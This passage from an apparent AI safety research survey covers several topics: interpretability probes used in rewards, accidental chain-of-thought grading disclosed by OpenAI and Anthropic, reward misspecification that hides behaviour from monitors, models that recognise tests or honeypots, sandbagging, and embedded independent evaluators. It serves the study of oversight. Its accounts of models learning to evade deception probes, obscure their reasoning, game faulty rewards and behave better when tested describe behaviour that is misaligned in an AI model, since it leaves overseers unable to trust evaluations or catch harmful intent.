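Byrnes proposes letting interpretability affect only part of a system. The idea comes from human compassion. People can feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs, and that the brain therefore already uses a kind of interpretability in its own training.

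On this account, the brain avoids the usual problem by updating beliefs and desires differently. Errors in prediction correct beliefs, while rewards change desires. In a simplified version, a list of numbers $b$ represents what the system believes about a plan, and the system values the plan at

$$V = w^\top b,$$

where the weights $w$ represent its desires. A probe reads $b$ and gives a low reward if the plan involves deception. The reward changes $w$, so the system comes to value such plans less. It does not change the network that produces $b$, which still has to predict the world accurately. Training therefore doesn't directly push the system to represent deception in a way the probe can't read. In an ordinary language model, the same update can change any weight, including those that determine what the probe sees.

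Byrnes later added an example of how the design could fail. In it, the system can already think of two deceptive plans, one that the probe detects and one that it misses. If the system happens to try the undetected plan, the reward will make it more likely to do so again, even though the reward didn't create the plan. A plan that partly evades the probe could also receive a partial reward and lead the system step by step to one that evades it completely. Byrnes thinks similar indirect effects make human kindness less reliable than it might be, and describes the proposal only as a research direction that is not obviously doomed.

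The main practical obstacle is that language models have no known division between beliefs and desires. A commenter suggested gradient routing, which restricts chosen updates to chosen parts of a network. Developers could use it to apply the probe's reward only to the weights responsible for desires. The commenter noted that such weights might not exist, and that forcing a model to develop them might make it less capable.

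### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Researchers already call models that score text "reward models" when they are used for training and "evaluation metrics" when they are used for measurement. Gehrmann argues that researchers in the two fields study nearly the same problem but seldom learn from each other. In an analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations were to papers in the other field.

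In one experiment, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on a test designed for reward models. The test used difficult pairs of translations and counted how often a model chose the one people had rated higher.

| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
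| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |

CometKiwi has only 550 million parameters, yet it did best on translations into Chinese and almost matched the best model on translations into German. It did worst on translations into English. The test's creators had not tried any translation metric when they concluded that difficult translations called for more sophisticated methods. On the summarisation task described earlier, a metric trained for the purpose also agreed with people better than the general language models did.

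Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods for collecting judgments, finding biases and checking calibration (whether the size of a score matches the quality of the text). Metrics researchers have studied calibration for years, but reward model benchmarks usually check only whether the best response gets the highest score. The experiments on accuracy showed that the gaps between scores also affect how well a policy learns.

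Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge, and warns that neither kind of model can replace the other. Before RLHF became common, researchers trained text generators on metrics that counted words shared with a reference text, and the generators learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. Gehrmann also fears a monoculture in which every developer optimises for the same few benchmarks. Some differences between the fields are legitimate, Gehrmann notes. A company's reward model has to reflect its own policies on matters such as refusals, while a metric should mean the same thing everywhere.

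Two teams can share a method for collecting judgments and still keep their instruments separate by recruiting different people, writing different questions and training different scoring models. In practice, the separation is already incomplete. Gehrmann points out that developers often use metrics to produce training data for reward models, and pay little attention to which metrics they use. If they later evaluate the policy with one of those metrics, they are using a measure that has already influenced the policy's training.

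## How held-out measurements become contaminated

All the proposals in the previous section depend on keeping some signal out of training. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had accidentally exposed their models' written reasoning, which they could have held out, to the reward calculation. Even without such mistakes, held-out measurements can lose their value, because training on a model's outputs also changes its reasoning and because developers act on test results.

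### Graders that read the reasoning

Reinforcement learning often uses language models as graders, which read a transcript of the work done by the model being trained and score it. If the transcript includes that model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning can affect the reward. OpenAI has a policy against this because reward pressure on the CoT can teach a model to hide its intent, as Baker and colleagues found.

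In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models. The error affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found it by scanning earlier runs with a system it had built to detect such grading automatically. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed a draft of the disclosure in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and reported that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

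To check for damage, OpenAI compared the scores graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no effect large enough to measure easily. It also tracked the models' monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict properties of their behaviour, and found that it stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again saw no effect on monitorability.

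OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the tests behind the second result. In some, researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and check whether a monitor can find evidence of the change in the reasoning. In others, experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something about the output, such as whether the model cheated. In its simplest form, the score is the share of true cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that correctly classifies 90% of each group scores 0.81, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25 on average.

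### What the tests could not rule out

Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, estimating that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. This figure is one person's judgement, not a calculation. The remaining doubt is mainly about effects too small for the tests to detect but large enough to matter in a very long training run.

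The comparison of graders had a noisy baseline, because two graders that can't see the reasoning also disagree if their prompts differ slightly. If they disagree 3% of the time, nobody would notice that access to the reasoning had changed another 1% of the scores. The reviewer supposes, for illustration, that the whole run involved ten trillion tokens. A 1% effect on 1.5% of the samples would then have touched

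$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5\times 10^{9}$$

tokens. Even after scaling down for the weak effect, this could be more training pressure than almost any published experiment on the subject has applied.

The monitorability score could also miss a narrow change. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking aims in 0.1% of the samples that the affected grader read, and the grader penalized only those samples. They would make up 15 of every million samples in the whole run. (The review's figure is ten times higher, which fits its 1% example instead.) Over a long run, the model might learn to stop mentioning those aims while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The tests would give the same score as before, because none of them measures whether the model mentions such aims.

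OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than the training of any released model did. The properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, did not change substantially. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for those properties. But rare remarks about a model's aims might respond to training at a different speed, and the reviewer suggested experiments that target them directly.

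The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model attempting something harmful, because the model's reasoning about the action would reveal the attempt. But developers would have lost evidence about the model's goals when that evidence could have changed their plans.

How convincing the case is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. After reading a draft of the review, OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but for commercial reasons it kept secret the scale of its reinforcement learning, which is needed to put an upper bound on the damage. The reviewer wrote that the published evidence would not be at all convincing to a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

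### The same error at Anthropic

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects three cases that Anthropic has reported. In a risk report update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error occurred only in tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

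Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that an earlier error in that model's training had exposed reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that graders had seen that model's reasoning too. Redwood attributes the Opus 4 case to unclear priorities, since Anthropic does not seem to have decided whether it wanted to keep the reasoning out of the reward.

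Reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives, as Redwood suggests, could have caught the largest of these errors. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a sample of 100 has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing the problem, provided the reader knows what to look for. The same audit would have at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error in Opus 4.6. For errors that rare, Redwood proposes an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in finished episodes and tests whether the reward changes. This checks whether the reasoning can affect the reward, whereas OpenAI's monitorability tests check for damage after the reasoning has been exposed.

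Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood had praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI had also believed it was doing this until it built a tool to check. A developer's sincere statement that it keeps a signal out of training is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also explains how it checks.

### Training on outputs alone

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* explains how training on outputs can also change reasoning that no grader sees. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that this effect has influenced Anthropic's models more than the accidents have. He guesses that Claude models write down much less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, largely because Claude models don't distinguish sharply between the spaces for reasoning and for answers. Habits that graders reward in answers could then carry over to the reasoning.

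Training with a faulty reward can completely disconnect a model's reasoning from its behaviour. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three language models on three tasks, using a correct reward for one copy of each model and a faulty reward for another. Neither reward depended on the reasoning.

| Task in the prompt | What the faulty reward favoured |
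|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring the answer by a Gemini model to the one by a Claude model |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others |

On average, the copies trained on the faulty rewards showed the behaviour those rewards favoured 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the other copies. The reasoning of the copies trained on the faulty rewards seldom revealed this behaviour. On the first task, some answers ran to three times the word limit after reasoning that was mainly about how to stay within it. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward. Its average score for telling which reward a model had been trained on was 0.17, which is below chance, because it so rarely flagged anything.

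Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons about what its prompt asks for, while training shapes what it does. Nothing in the reward makes the two agree. The setting is harsher than most real training, since each faulty reward contradicts the prompt outright. The monitor also could not see the outputs, where an answer three times too long would be obvious, so the experiment is more worrying for faults that are hard to see in an output.

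They also found a partial remedy that requires no prior knowledge of the fault. They gathered outputs that had earned different rewards and asked a language model to describe what the reward seemed to favour. They kept the description that most helped an untrained model earn reward, then added it to the training prompts. This improved monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and some models began to state in their reasoning that they needed to write faulty code. Developers could also use an accurate description to repair the reward.

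### Reasoning from earlier models

Developers also train new models on text that earlier models wrote, so one contaminated run can affect later ones. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes does this, and that a new model may inherit its predecessor's habit of leaving things out. The reviewer thinks this inheritance and spillover from outputs are plausibly more important than the small share of reasoning that OpenAI graded by accident. A commenter said that training on even informative reasoning could do harm by teaching a model that its reasoning should look presentable before it has had a chance to reason about misbehaviour.

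OpenAI's view of these indirect pressures has become more pessimistic. In December 2025, it reported that monitorability rose early in two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and then changed little, though the company warned that much larger runs might reduce monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased the first, and reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase the second. Although both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, OpenAI concludes that its models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

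OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its reasoning is shorter and less informative. Most of the difference disappears when Astra reasons at greater length. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

### Tests that a model recognises

A behavioural test can fail in a similar way if the model can tell that it is a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, it will misbehave in 2% of them. If its successor recognises 95%, it will misbehave in 0.5%. The successor looks four times better on the tests, but it misbehaves just as often in real use.

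OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations on current models. Training can strengthen this awareness even when it includes no test questions. Redwood Research gives the example of honeypots, which are staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. If developers train on some honeypots and test on others made by the same process, the model may learn what honeypots have in common and how they differ from real use. Its good behaviour on the test honeypots would then be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

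Less informative reasoning also makes this problem harder to measure. In the Astra system card, OpenAI counts how often the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and how often it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Both counts depend on what the model writes down, so a fall in either could mean that the model is less aware of its grader or only that it mentions the grader less.

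### Revising training until the test passes

Developers can also overfit a test by changing the training after each failure until a model passes. The pressure to do this is strong when a test decides whether a model can be used. OpenAI now requires its strongest models to pass alignment evaluations before staff can use them widely. This keeps some bad models out, but it also gives the people who train the models a reason to learn what behavior passes the evaluations.

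The meaning of a test result therefore depends partly on when the developer wrote the test. Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. A test built after training cannot have influenced that model, though it can influence the next one. In the same revision, OpenAI explained how one honeypot evaluation was related to the model's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also tested the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. It had a separate attacking model write half of the prompts for these tests and used none of that attacker's prompts in training.

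Monitoring can feed back into training in the same way. OpenAI values it partly because its findings suggest ways to improve the model's alignment. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this drop may be only apparent, because Astra is also less likely to write down incriminating thoughts. Astra also did better on OpenAI's tests of whether it respects security boundaries, which makes it more likely that at least part of the drop is real. However, Astra's awareness of being tested limits what those results can show.

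### What OpenAI's practice protects

OpenAI's first safeguard is a rule that it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on reasoning (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). After the accidents, OpenAI kept the rule and added automatic detection. This guards against graders that read the reasoning, but not against spillover from outputs, faulty rewards or text inherited from earlier models.

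Guan and colleagues also promise that OpenAI will report monitorability in the system cards of its leading reasoning models for as long as reasoning remains an important part of its safety strategy. Publishing the score lets outsiders notice a decline whatever the cause, as happened with Astra. The score has its own version of the reuse problem, which Guan and colleagues found and corrected. In one training run, the score appeared to fall on a test of sandbagging because the model had almost stopped sandbagging, and most of the remaining cases were chance errors with nothing for a monitor to find.

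They correct for this by holding out data within the test. For each problem, they draw 30 samples under normal conditions and 30 with a change meant to cause the behaviour. They use 60% of the samples to decide whether the change had a real effect, and only the other 40% to compute the score. If they used the same samples for both, chance fluctuations that helped a problem qualify would also inflate its measured effect.

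OpenAI monitors more than a model's reasoning. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of probes of internal activity, a language model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, with people to respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. If a model's reasoning becomes less informative, the probes or the record of its actions may still reveal a problem. But like any detector, the system becomes a weaker check if developers use its findings to decide what to train away.

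OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) supplements fixed tests and monitoring with adversarial auditing, which stress-tests a model's alignment. It is harder to overfit a model to auditors who look for new failures each time than to a fixed list of questions. But the auditors' results are harder to compare across models, since a model may do better only because its auditors searched less well.

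### What Anthropic's practice protects

Anthropic has put less weight on written reasoning. Redwood Research observes that the company's risk reports depend little on monitoring that reasoning, and that preserving it was not a top priority. The accidental grading therefore weakened Anthropic's published safety case less than a similar error would have at a company that relied on reasoning. Anthropic can also examine a model's internal activity, as it did when studying grader awareness in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

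This leaves Anthropic with one fewer independent check. If a model misbehaves and there is no sign of intent in its reasoning, researchers may conclude that it made an honest mistake when training had taught it not to write the intent down. Redwood also worries about the process that allowed the errors, because a similar error could put a honeypot or an internal probe into training. That would be a more serious problem for a company whose safety case relies on those tools.

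### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders cannot check most of these safeguards from published documents. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also says evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

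Apollo Research has begun piloting a similar arrangement at OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes an embedded evaluation as one in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. One claim the paper proposes testing is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally. Evaluators could also test the claim that no grader reads the reasoning by altering the reasoning in past episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

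Access of this kind could give evaluators information that Redwood's reviewer lacked, such as the scale of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, but they may not be able to publish it. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

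That assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not about contaminated tests, but the same limits would apply to a review of training. Readers would learn whether the evaluators believed a test had stayed out of training, but would often have to take the reasons on trust. Evaluators inside a company also have to decide how much to tell its staff. If they explain exactly how a model failed, developers can fix the cause, but can also train the next model to pass the test. Evaluators who want to reuse a test would need to withhold some of its questions.
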